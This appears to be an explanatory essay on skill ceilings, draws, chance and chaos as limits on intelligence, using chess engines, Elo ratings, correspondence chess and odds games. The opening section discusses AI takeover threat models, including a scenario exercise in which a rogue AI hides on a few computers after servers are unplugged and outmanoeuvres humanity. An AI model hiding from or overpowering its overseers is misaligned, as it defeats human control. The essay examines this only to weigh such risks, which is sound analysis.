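# Skill ceilings, chaos and chance as limits on what intelligence can achieve

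## What a skill ceiling is and why it matters

People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much intelligence can achieve on its own. They often imagine a contest between a superintelligence, meaning a system with far more cognitive ability than any human but still subject to physical law, and a larger coalition of people and weaker AI systems. Some writers expect the superintelligence to win almost regardless of the coalition's size. Others think there are limits to what its greater ability can achieve, because some games end in draws between competent players, luck outweighs skill in others, and small measurement errors can grow until nobody can predict what comes next.

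*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, leans towards the view that a superintelligence would win. Its author took part in a scenario exercise in Washington in which an AI went openly rogue and the players unplugged all the servers internationally. This took them a few months, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, so they counted the game as lost. The exercise is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because the result reflects what the players believed. The author also thinks the result depends critically on what the rogue AI is up against, and the players had switched off every AI that might have competed with it. If friendly AIs can fight for control as hard as hostile ones, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls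 the "strategy-stealing assumption", the outcome depends on the numbers on each side.

Erik Hoel takes the other side in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. He assumes, for the sake of argument, a machine 100 times smarter than a human in every domain people engage in, and still gives it no chance of conquering the world alone. He compares this to StarCraft, a computer strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. He thinks great human players would probably beat the machine consistently if it started 30 seconds late, because the game runs no faster for a player who thinks faster. Hoel didn't test this with actual matches, so his claim is also based on intuition.

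Other writers consider contests in which humans have AI on their side. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman compare an AI that has long-term plans of its own with a human equipped with AI tools that pursue only short-term goals. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, similarly suggests that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people might beat a much smarter rogue AI.

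### Ceiling, headroom and returns

A *skill ceiling* is the best result that any player, however able, could achieve in a task. *Headroom* is the distance between the best current performance and that ceiling. *Returns to intelligence* are how much an agent's results improve as its cognitive ability rises. On a graph of results against ability, the ceiling is the height the curve never passes, headroom is the vertical gap between the best current result and that height, and returns are the slope of the curve.

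*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives two reasons why headroom can be small. The task may be so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that nobody can do it well. Most people learn as children how to force a draw in tic-tac-toe every time, so a superintelligence could do no better against them. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives pinball as an example of a task that is too hard, since no player can plan a shot across more than a few bounces. Chess falls between these extremes, since good play is difficult but possible, and machines have beaten the best humans since 1997.

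Skill can also keep growing when there is little value left to gain from it. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of forks, whose value may lie mostly in having a handle with prongs on the end. Designers could go on improving forks forever, and a machine might do so faster, but if forks are already 95% as good as they can be, no designer will make one that is twice as good. The essay's guess is that the domains that matter for AI risk have a lot of headroom, though it calls this an open question.

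How much each gain in intelligence improves results matters separately from how high the ceiling is. Barak and Edelman argue that returns to intelligence diminish as plans reach further into the future, and they cite data on Swedish men who took army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. Those chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If long-range strategy rewarded cognitive ability most, one would expect the scores to be in the reverse order.

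AI Impacts accepts part of this but argues that the skill needed for the best possible performance need not fall as the horizon lengthens, because finding good rules of thumb for an unpredictable setting can be very hard. The gain from each extra unit of intelligence does fall. If running a company also takes charisma, a trade-off between charisma and intelligence would explain the Swedish scores. The data is also limited as evidence about superintelligence because it covers only the range of human ability, and a curve that is shallow there could steepen or flatten beyond it.

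### Draws, chance and chaos

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic statement of the view that these limits oppose. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and that could analyse it all. For such a mind, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. He thought scientific progress moved the human mind towards this intelligence, but that the mind would always remain infinitely far from it. Still, his picture suggests that more intelligence should always bring more foresight, and that more foresight should bring better results.

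Draws limit the value of ability even for a mind like that. A *drawish* game is one in which a side can make small errors and still not lose, so strong players mostly draw. One example is a 2025 chess game between Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, and a team that anyone could join on the website Chess.com. The team chose its moves by vote, with advice from mentors. The game lasted six and a half weeks, according to Michigan Public (2025), and started from a shuffled arrangement of the pieces, which made memorised openings useless. The Week in Chess recorded that Carlsen gained a small edge but could not exploit it. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, by TarjeiJS, reports that his more than 143,000 opponents forced a draw after 32 moves by repeating the position. Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people in a similar game in 1999, and Viswanathan Anand later beat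 nearly 70,000, as Rediff (2025) noted, so Carlsen's draw does not prove that coalitions can match a champion. But Carlsen needed the crowd to make a losing mistake, and because it made none, he only drew despite his greater ability.

Chance sets a different kind of ceiling, on how often anyone can be right. Suppose players must call each toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The best possible strategy is to call heads always, which is right 60% of the time, and no amount of thought improves on it. The other 40% is *irreducible uncertainty*, which is what remains after a player has made the best use of the available information. A naive guesser who calls heads at random on 60% of tosses will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), only eight percentage points below the best strategy. Over ten tosses the naive guesser finishes ahead about one time in four, and level nearly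 one time in five. This spread of results at a fixed level of skill is *variance*. It can hide differences in skill in a short contest, but over a thousand tosses the better strategy almost always comes out ahead.

*Chaos* is behaviour in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every hour and ruins the forecast once it has grown a thousandfold. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so the forecast is good for about ten hours. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend that to about twenty hours, and a further thousandfold improvement to about thirty. In general, the useful life of the forecast is the doubling time multiplied by $\log_2(\text{tolerable error}/\text{initial error})$, so each extension of the same length requires multiplying the precision by the same factor. The *predictability horizon* is the time after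 which a forecast is no better than the long-run average. For weather, Heninger and Johnson put it at roughly ten days. They argue that chaos puts a ceiling on some kinds of prediction, even for unlimited cognitive ability, because Laplace's predictor needs an exact starting state, which no real observer has.

### How Elo ratings measure a gap in skill

Chess players have a standard way to turn a difference in skill into a forecast. An *Elo rating* is a number attached to each player, and the gap between two ratings predicts their average score against each other, where a win counts as one point, a draw as half and a loss as nothing. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by $d$ points, the player's expected score per game is

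$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Rearranged, the formula gives $E/(1-E) = 10^{d/400}$. Every 400 points of advantage therefore multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

| Rating gap | $10^{-d/400}$ | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.562 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 (1 in 11) |
| 2,449 | 0.00000075 | 0.99999925 | about 1 in 1.3 million |

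The chess engine Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3,549, which is 2,449 points above the roughly 1,100 that titotal estimates for himself. He warns that using ratings to estimate the chance of winning is crude when the difference is very large. He thinks his real chance is probably much lower than the ratings imply, about the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code.

The formula predicts an expected score, which counts a draw as half a point, rather than a probability of winning. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* rates a newer Stockfish at 3,700 against Carlsen's peak of 2,882, which gives theoretical odds of about 100 to 1. But top-level chess produces so many draws that Carlsen's one expected point would almost certainly come from two draws, according to a footnote in the post. The formula also uses only the difference between ratings,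 so it doesn't account for a ceiling. Against an opponent that never loses from the starting position, nobody can average more than half a point a game. A rating 100 points above that opponent's would predict an average of 0.64, which no player could achieve. So if perfect play in a game leads to a draw, ratings in that game have a maximum, whatever its value.

Elo also squeezes each player into a single number. Calcagni (2024), in *Can AI quantity beat AI quality*, prefers a system called TrueSkill, which gives each player a bell curve: the mean is the estimated skill and the variance is the uncertainty about that estimate. (That is doubt about how good the player is. The variance in the coin example remains even when everyone knows exactly how good both guessers are.)

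### Three claims that people run together

People arguing about the limits of superintelligence often conflate three claims: that skill has a ceiling, that humans are near it, and that a skill advantage below the ceiling does not decide who wins. Each can be true while the others are false, and they need different evidence.

The claim that a skill ceiling exists is the easiest to defend but, alone, the least informative. Any game with fixed rules has a best achievable result, and physical law presumably sets one for most other tasks, but this does not show how high the ceiling is. *The Problem*, a document that urges governments to act against catastrophe from AI, asserts that "there isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities". This denies only that ceilings are at human level, so they could still exist above it. A proof that nobody can forecast some chaotic system does not refute that claim,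 unless a superintelligence would need that forecast.

How close humans are to the skill ceiling depends on the task. They have reached it in tic-tac-toe but not in chess, where an engine is rated some 800 points above the human record and the ceiling is at least that high. AI Impacts explains that in a struggle for control, a superintelligence would have only a modest advantage if people, perhaps helped by narrow AI, were close to the ceiling on many of the skills involved, but a serious one if they were far below it on important skills. A person with a chess engine plays far better than a person without one, so the remaining room for improvement should be measured from what humans can do with their tools.

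A more skilled player may still lose below the skill ceiling, because the outcome depends on the contest as well as the players. Hoel imagines a superintelligence playing chess with only its king and pawns against a casual player with a full set. He expects the casual player to win easily, even though the gap in ability is unchanged. AI Impacts argues more generally that the case for AI takeover assumes a lead in intelligence will eventually outweigh any lead in money, allies or social standing, and finds no reason to believe this. The usual reply is that real conflict is a *rich domain*, with so many options that a less able agent cannot consider everything a more able one might do.

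An edge over a rival can still do harm when both are near a skill ceiling. Elite sprinters all run close to the limit of the human body, yet a hundredth of a second can decide a race. When success depends on beating a rival, a small lead can decide the outcome if the rules don't allow a draw and the effect of chance is small compared with the lead.

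## Why the best chess engines mostly draw

The strongest chess players are engines, programs that search through possible continuations and score the positions they reach. When the best engines play each other from the normal starting position, nearly every game is a draw. The better engine's lead disappears because chess tends to end in a draw when both sides play well, not because of luck, since the game has no dice or hidden cards.

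### How a game absorbs small errors

Every chess position has a true value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there: a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Strictly speaking, a move is a mistake only if it makes that result worse for the player who made it. A clumsy move that keeps a drawn position drawn is not a mistake in this sense, because the player can still draw against perfect play.

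Engines can rarely calculate to the end of the game, so they estimate who is ahead with a number called the evaluation. An evaluation of +1 used to mean an advantage worth about one pawn. Stockfish's developers now scale it so that a side at +1 wins half the time when two copies of Stockfish play with a minute each and 0.6 seconds added per move. At 0, nearly every game is a draw.

White starts slightly ahead because of the first move. The organisers of TCEC, the Top Chess Engine Championship, put this advantage at 0.15 to 0.20 on traditional engines. Suppose Black then plays two second-rate moves that cost 0.15 each. White is now about 0.5 ahead, which is unpleasant for Black but still well short of the level at which White wins half the games. If Black makes no more slips, the game should end in a draw. (The older and newer scales don't match exactly, but the starting position is far from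 a win on both.)

The rules also help the defender. A king and bishop cannot checkmate a lone king, so a player can finish a bishop ahead and still not win. A player who has no legal move but is not in check draws by stalemate. Players can also claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, or after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

Stronger players make fewer and smaller errors, so fewer of their games reach a position that is winning for one side. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, held that proper play by both sides should end in a draw. But 75% of the games in his 1886 title match had a winner, compared with under 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022).

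Nobody has proved Steinitz's view that chess is a draw if neither side errs, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved this for checkers. Theorists call their result a weak solution because it supplies a strategy for reaching the best possible result from the starting position. A strong solution would supply one for every position, while an ultra-weak solution establishes only the result of perfect play. Chess players have complete databases only for positions with up to seven pieces, and the game starts with 32.

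Despite that gap, people have claimed that chess is solved. *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, a 2025 forum thread by the hobbyist Jouni Uski, describes 100-game matches between two versions of Stockfish. They drew 98% of the games with a minute each and all of them with two minutes each, and Uski declared chess solved. Another poster, Peter Berger, replied that chess is most probably a draw but that he had seen no serious attempt to solve it. Berger's position is stronger, because a hundred draws show only that neither version could beat the other, and two versions of one program could easily share a blind spot.

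### Draws become more common as play improves

The longest record of this trend comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days or weeks for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines, so its world championship is now close to a contest between engines with human supervisors. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, lists the results of the first 32 finals, and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives the figures for the 33rd.

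| Final | Years | Games counted | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 120 | 52 | 43.3% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 105 | 71 | 67.6% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 92.6% |

Players win by playing better even less often than the last two rows suggest. The forum post *32nd ICCF WC statistics* shows that one competitor lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final. The games without him ended in 116 draws and four wins, and only one of those wins was ordinary, according to The Spectator. The champion, Jon Edwards, won two games and drew fourteen. One of his wins came from a clerical error, as he admits in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), and the other was against the player who lost 13 times. In the 33rd final, all ten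 wins followed the sudden death of a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, and ten players shared the title.

Edwards also ran his old correspondence games through modern engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. This supports the view that draws have become more common because players make fewer errors, not because they have become timid. In the 32nd final he spent thousands of hours trying to win a single game and failed.

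When both players rely on the same engine, the draw rate partly measures how alike they are, because neither is likely to punish a mistake that the engine can't detect. A poster in Uski (2023), *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, remarked that so many draws in the final are no surprise when all 17 competitors are effectively playing Stockfish. But draws are also common between different engines. *WCCC Shashchess* describes how the team behind the engine ShashChess prepared for the World Computer Chess Championship. The team expected a high draw rate from ordinary openings, even between engines of unequal strength on different hardware. Stockfish's developers report draw rates approaching 100% against other engines of similar strength, from the starting position or any balanced opening.

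How steeply do draws rise with strength? The statistician Mark Glickman built a model of this while designing a new rating system for the ICCF. In Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, each player has a strength $\theta$. Leaving aside the advantage of moving first, the chances of a win for player 1, a win for player 2 and a draw are in proportion to

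$$e^{\theta_1}, \qquad e^{\theta_2}, \qquad e^{\beta_0 + (1+\beta_1)(\theta_1+\theta_2)/2}.$$

For two players of equal strength $\theta$, dividing all three terms by $e^{\theta}$ gives

$$P(\text{draw}) = \frac{e^{\beta_0+\beta_1\theta}}{2+e^{\beta_0+\beta_1\theta}}.$$

If $\beta_1$ were zero, beginners would draw as often as champions. Glickman used 392,658 games that finished between 2016 and early 2022 to find the values that best predicted later results from earlier ones, which were $\beta_0 = 0.353$ and $\beta_1 = 0.570$. With these values, the formula predicts that two players rated 1500 ($\theta = 0$) draw 41.6% of their games, rising to about 79% for two players rated 2000 and 95% for two rated 2500. Instead of these estimates, the ICCF adopted settings that imply 60% and 80% at the two ends of this range, because its officials wanted draws to move top players' ratings more.

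Stronger correspondence players probably also use engines more intensively, so Glickman's data can't separate human skill from computer help. Games played in person at a board partly avoid this problem. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, examined 3.9 million such games and found that draws rose from about 24% to 28% after neural-network engines became freely available in 2020. The rise was about as large when the same two players met again with the same colours. Players rated 2000 afterwards drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before.

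Their ratings hardly changed, because ratings measure players relative to one another and don't rise when everyone improves equally. The study has no data on how players prepared, and the pandemic interrupted play at the same time, so the evidence for a link with engines is mainly the timing. But the pattern is what we would expect if players had studied with better engines and made fewer losing mistakes.

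### Why the engine championship uses unfair openings

TCEC has to produce a winner, but games from balanced openings seldom produce a convincing one. Its organisers estimate that strong, closely matched engines playing slowly from balanced positions would draw nearly 90% of their games. If 95 games of a 100-game final were drawn, one engine would win at least three of the other five even if the two were equally good, so luck could easily decide the title.

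The organisers therefore make the engines start from openings that favour one side. Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) explains how Jeroen Noomen and his helpers chose the 50 openings for the 2025 final. They had Stockfish and its rival Leela Chess Zero (LCZero) analyse each candidate for around 7–10 minutes on a very fast computer. Most of the chosen openings left one side between 0.90 and 1.10 ahead, on the edge between a win and a draw. A small error can change the result from there, whereas a level position would still be drawn and an overwhelming one still won.

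The two engines play each opening twice, swapping colours after the first game, because always having the better side would be a large advantage. Suppose White wins half the games from an opening and draws the other half. An engine that always played White would average 0.75 points a game against an equal opponent. With the swap, each engine should average one point per pair of games.

The pair is also the right unit for judging who played better. If White wins both games, each engine has one win, and the score doesn't indicate which is stronger. If the pair ends 1.5–0.5 or 2–0, one engine did better than the other. An uneven score also proves that at least one engine made a mistake in the strict sense, because perfect players would get the same result from the opening whichever of them had White, and each pair would finish 1–1.

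Chessdom lists the finals that Stockfish has won, including these five:

| Season | Ended | Runner-up | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Stockfish's losses | Stockfish's score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2019 | LCZero | 10 | 81 | 9 | 50.5 |
| 21 | 2021 | LCZero | 19 | 74 | 7 | 56 |
| 25 | 2023 | LCZero | 27 | 50 | 23 | 52 |
| 28 | 2025 | LCZero | 36 | 43 | 21 | 57.5 |
| 29 | 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 59 |

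Draws fell from 81 to 36 while the engines improved, the opposite of what happened in correspondence chess. Sharper openings are the most likely reason. The organisers once aimed for a draw rate of 65–80% in the final, but recent finals have had far fewer draws. Stockfish's opponent also changed in Season 29, the first final in many seasons without LCZero. The newcomer Reckless plays aggressively, which may have produced more wins for both sides. The change of opponent can't explain most of the fall, because draws had already dropped to 43 in Season 28, when Stockfish was still playing a later version of LCZero.

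Stockfish also lost 23 games in the Season 29 final, compared with nine in Season 14, although it won the match far more convincingly. Many of those losses presumably came from openings in which it had the worse side. Its wins exceeded its losses by 18 over the 50 pairs. An engine can win at most two more games than its opponent in a pair, so at least nine pairs must have ended unevenly, and in each of those one of the engines made a mistake that changed the result. These engines are close enough to perfection to draw from the normal starting position, but harder positions still expose differences between them.

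### How draws shrink a rating gap

Draws also make a better engine look only slightly better on the Elo scale. Suppose an engine wins 8% of its games against a rival, loses 2% and draws 90%. The engine's average score is $0.08 + 0.90/2 = 0.53$. The Elo formula, rearranged to give the rating gap, yields

$$d = 400\log_{10}\frac{0.53}{0.47} \approx 21.$$

An engine that wins four times as often as it loses is only 21 Elo points ahead if about 90% of the games are draws. If only the decisive games counted, it would score 80% and the gap would be about 241 points. The Stockfish developers call a similar result of 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws a convincing win, but it corresponds to a gap of only about 60 points.

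The draw rate also limits the rating gap between two engines. If 95% of their games are draws and the stronger engine wins all the others, it scores 52.5%, which corresponds to a lead of about 17 Elo points. It can widen that lead only by turning some of the draws into wins.

Some enthusiasts therefore prefer a rating that ignores draws, which they call WILO, for wins and losses. In the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Ed Schröder posted a WILO list in which Stockfish 13 had 1,157 wins and 46 losses. Such a rating hides the fact that most games are drawn, so the ordinary score is more informative about how much a lead in skill achieves. An engine that wins 8 games in 100 against its rival, loses 2 and draws 90 is clearly better, but it still fails to win 92 of them.

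### What more computing power buys

Looking further ahead in chess takes a lot of computation because the number of continuations multiplies with every move. If each player had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead (counting each side's move separately) would mean checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean checking a million. Engines reduce the computation by discarding most moves early. At a depth of 50, Stockfish 15.1 effectively considers about 1.5 moves at each step, out of the 20 to 40 usually available. The computation still grows exponentially with depth, but more slowly.

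Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured what engines gained from this extra search. They collected results for chess programs from 1957 to 2019, when the programs' computing power grew by a factor of about 100 million. Each tenfold increase came with a gain of about 242 Elo points, which predicts a score of about 80% against the weaker program. A doubling would be worth about 73 points. IBM's team had assumed about 200 points per tenfold increase when it planned Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov.

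Computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings in this data, but that figure probably overstates hardware's contribution, because programmers were improving their algorithms over the same decades and a regression can't easily separate two things that rise together. Thompson and colleagues cite a study estimating that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more power. The figure of 242 is also an average over a period when most programs were far below the skill ceiling. Between today's top engines, a tenfold increase in computing power could make much less difference from the normal starting position, because few draws are left to turn into wins and few losses are left to avoid.

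In 2018 the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used the history of chess ratings to question the idea that AI will improve explosively. Computers had been getting exponentially faster for decades and algorithms had improved too, but the ratings of the best programs had risen steadily, by roughly 50 points a year. He concluded that exponential growth in an AI system's inputs can produce much slower growth in its performance.

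Readers objected that the straight line depends on the scale. Felten's follow-up, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, converts each Elo rating into an exponential version he calls ExpElo, which uses the ratio of two ratings instead of the difference and makes exactly the same predictions. On that scale, chess programs improved exponentially. The result from Thompson and colleagues can be restated in the same way. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 Elo points or, equivalently, multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by $10^{242/400}$, or about four.

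Felten replied that Elo is the more natural measure because chess officials chose it long before this debate and divide players into classes that each span the same number of Elo points. This defence is weak because officials wanted a convenient way to rank people and had no reason to care about the shape of AI progress. One reader, Sami Liedes, argued that results only put players in order, so any numbers assigned to that order are arbitrary. Felten granted that this was arguably right for chess, but thought other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images a system mislabels.

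He had a better argument, which works on either scale. A player who makes a mistake in the strict sense on 1% of moves, in games of 50 moves, errs about once every two games, so she plays about half her games perfectly. Against a perfect opponent, she draws those games and, at worst, loses the rest. Her average score is therefore at least 25%, which puts her no more than about 200 points below perfect play. A low error rate therefore implies that a player is near the ceiling.

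Citing research by Ken Regan, Felten put the rating of perfect play at around 3600 and expected progress to level off within a few years. He thought AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that had taught itself chess, might already be at 3500. Some of his readers saw AlphaZero as evidence that engines could still improve a lot. One, an International Master in correspondence chess, thought its new style of play refuted the idea of a nearby ceiling.

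Later events partly supported both sides. Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, and Ben-Moshe and Genesove identify that release as its largest improvement between 2015 and 2023. Stockfish 15.1 later passed 4000 on some rating lists. This doesn't directly refute Felten's figure of 3600, because ratings from different lists aren't comparable. They depend on the opponents, the openings, the time allowed and the rating that anchors the list. Felten's general prediction has held up better than the figure. Progress among the top engines is now so hard to detect from balanced positions that developers use unbalanced openings and tens of thousands of games to measure it.

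Michael Morehouse, another reader, objected that a machine's influence can keep growing after its play is nearly perfect, because people can make as many copies of it as they like. Felten replied that more near-perfect chess players would change little about human life. That is true of chess, but it doesn't resolve Morehouse's concern about machines that run companies or economies, where more copies of a good decision-maker would be useful.

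### Mistakes that even top engines make

The best engines still misjudge some positions that people find easy. One kind is the fortress, a setup that the side with fewer pieces can hold forever because the attacker can't break through. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows an example in which White has extra rooks that can't achieve anything, while Black moves the king back and forth. Stockfish rates this as winning for White until its search reaches the fifty-move rule. LCZero does no better on such positions. A commenter on the post explains that the weakness persists because developers accept a change only if it passes a series of test games, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them hasn't improved results enough to justify the added complexity.

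Edwards found a related weakness in positions where the pawns are locked and a plan takes dozens of moves. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (Edwards, 2023), he calls computers "tactical monsters and positional masters" but says they fall short at long-term planning in such structures. He tried to exploit this in the 32nd final by slowly forcing an opponent's pawn down the board. He believed he could complete the plan, but it would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the rules would have given his opponent a draw first. He had to try something else, and the game still ended in a draw.

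Engines can also miss quick checkmates. Stockfish discards over 90% of the moves available to it, so it sometimes overlooks a checkmate that a slower program would find by checking every move. Discarding moves still makes Stockfish stronger overall, because it can look much further ahead in other positions.

These gaps rarely help a human opponent avoid losing. A person would have to steer the game into a fortress or a locked position without first making a losing mistake, and avoiding such a mistake against an engine is hard, at least when both sides start with all their pieces. Two engines draw because neither makes a mistake the other can exploit, while even a world champion makes such mistakes often enough to lose most games against a modern engine. Stockfish's developers say it has become almost impossible to rate the program on the human scale, because a person would first have to play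 it long enough to get a few draws and wins.

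## Chess at odds: skill against material

A person who can't draw with an engine from the normal starting position may still beat one that starts with pieces missing. Chess players call this handicap *odds*. At queen odds, the stronger player begins without a queen. If the two players score equally, the queen is worth about as much as the difference in skill between them. Odds games therefore let people measure how much skill it takes to make up for having fewer resources.

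Chess players usually count material by giving a pawn one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. Each side starts with 39 points, plus the king.

### An amateur with an extra queen

With a rating of about 1100, titotal has almost no chance of beating Stockfish 14 from the normal starting position. To find out how many pieces Stockfish would have to start without before he could win, he played it at the strongest setting on the chess website Lichess, where it took about a second per move.

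| Stockfish's missing pieces | Points | Games | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 10 | one loss, about 90% won |
| Two bishops | 6 | 4 | two wins, two losses |
| Rook | 5 | about 50 | one win, about 2% |
| Knight | 3 | a few | all lost |

At queen odds, he tried to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever he could. He started with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 points to 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish would have few pieces left to trap his.

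The rook games went much worse, although a rook is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops. titotal attributes this to the rook sitting in the corner until late in the game, which meant he was in effect playing the opening against Stockfish on equal terms. By the time his extra rook could take part, he had usually lost most of his lead. The two-bishop result is also very uncertain, because a player whose true chance of winning was anywhere from about 10% to 90% could easily win two games out of four.

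titotal meant the experiment as a reply to an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles compared humanity fighting a much smarter AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to discuss the details because the amateur should expect to lose. titotal answered that the same reasoning would make it "obvious" that Stockfish could beat him without its queen, which it couldn't. He concluded that some gap in resources will always be too large to overcome, however intelligent the side with fewer resources is. He admitted that one can learn very little from the games about what would count as an extra queen in a conflict with a real AI, where secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side.

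### Why Stockfish plays badly without its queen

Stockfish looks for the move that leaves it best placed after the strongest reply. This works well in a level position, because a trap that fails against a good reply usually makes things worse. But when it plays without a queen, every move probably loses against perfect play. Searching for the least bad outcome then does little to separate positions that any amateur would win from those where most would go wrong. titotal thought a grandmaster might do better against him than the engine did, by choosing positions he would find difficult.

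Stockfish's developers also tune it on games in which both sides start with all their pieces, so its evaluations may be unreliable when one side starts without a queen. Either problem could explain titotal's easy wins. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, Stockfish's longtime rival, ran into both.

Unfamiliar positions caused trouble even when the handicap was small. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) reported that the engine played reasonably without a rook and a knight but poorly without bishops, even though the bishops are worth less. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the ordinary network evaluated positions as if the missing bishops were still there.

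*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) shows how much a search algorithm's assumption about its opponent matters. Joshi tested two algorithms at queen odds against a fixed opponent. Ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find the best replies, while Joshi's alternative, search-contempt, assumes that the opponent will keep making mistakes.

| Positions searched per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, search-contempt |
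|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, more computation made the ordinary search play worse. A shallow search still chooses tricks that a weak opponent might miss, but a deeper one finds the refutations and rejects them. With the other assumption about the opponent, the same increase in computation raised the win rate from 58% to 82%. So the benefit of extra computation in these games depended on what the program assumed about its opponent.

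### How Leela exploits human mistakes

The odds versions of Leela began with a setting called contempt, which specifies how much weaker the opponent is. The engine adjusts its estimated chances of a win, a draw and a loss accordingly. For knight odds, the developers suggested settings that correspond to a player rated 2700 facing one rated 250 points lower. With this adjustment, Leela avoids forced exchanges of pieces, which would simplify the game for the side with more material.

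For about a year the bots relied on contempt alone, according to the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. Volunteers then trained much stronger networks specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the training data as knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitates strong human players.

A commenter on the post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* identifies the imitators as versions of Maia, a network that predicts the moves people of a given rating would play. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. Because human mistakes are partly predictable, a program can steer the game towards positions where they are likely,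 instead of only waiting for them.

Search-contempt, which the bots adopted in 2025, builds this into the calculation. When it is Leela's turn in a line of play, the search looks for the best move as usual. When it is the opponent's turn, the search explores replies only up to a fixed number of visits, then stops updating its estimate of how likely each reply is. Suppose the limit is 40 visits, and 30 of them went to a tempting blunder and 10 to the correct reply. From then on, the search gives the blunder a 75% probability, even if a longer search would show that it loses.

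Say the trap gives Leela an average score of 0.8 if the opponent blunders and 0.1 otherwise, while a quiet alternative gives 0.2 whatever the opponent does. The search values the trap at

$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.625,$$

so Leela sets it. An ordinary search would eventually settle on the correct reply, value the trap at about 0.1 and choose the quiet move. Joshi puts the gain from search-contempt at about 150 Elo points against people online.

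The resulting style would be reckless in normal chess. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observed that playing the best moves matters much less at odds than keeping up the tension, and that the side giving odds often has to accept an even worse position, for instance by sacrificing more pawns. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the bots, explained in the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) that a 1% chance of a win or draw is better than a 0.001% chance.

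### Results against masters and grandmasters

Before these programs, engines struggled to beat grandmasters when giving up even a knight. Marcogio9 cites three matches in which the engine Komodo Dragon won three games, drew eight and lost ten. Leela with contempt alone lost 7–3 to the Czech grandmaster David Navara in March 2024. Later that year, the specialised network won 14 games, drew two and lost two in an unofficial match with the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, who had 15 minutes a game plus 10 seconds a move.

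Leela found slower games harder. In January 2025 it played eight games against Joel Benjamin, a former US champion then aged 60, who had an hour plus 30 seconds a move. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* records that Benjamin won the first two games, Leela won one and the other five were draws. *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, from the Vietnamese news site VnExpress, attributes his two wins to blocked positions with symmetrical pawns, a traditional weakness of engines. He later drew games in which he had more material, since a draw was enough to protect his lead.

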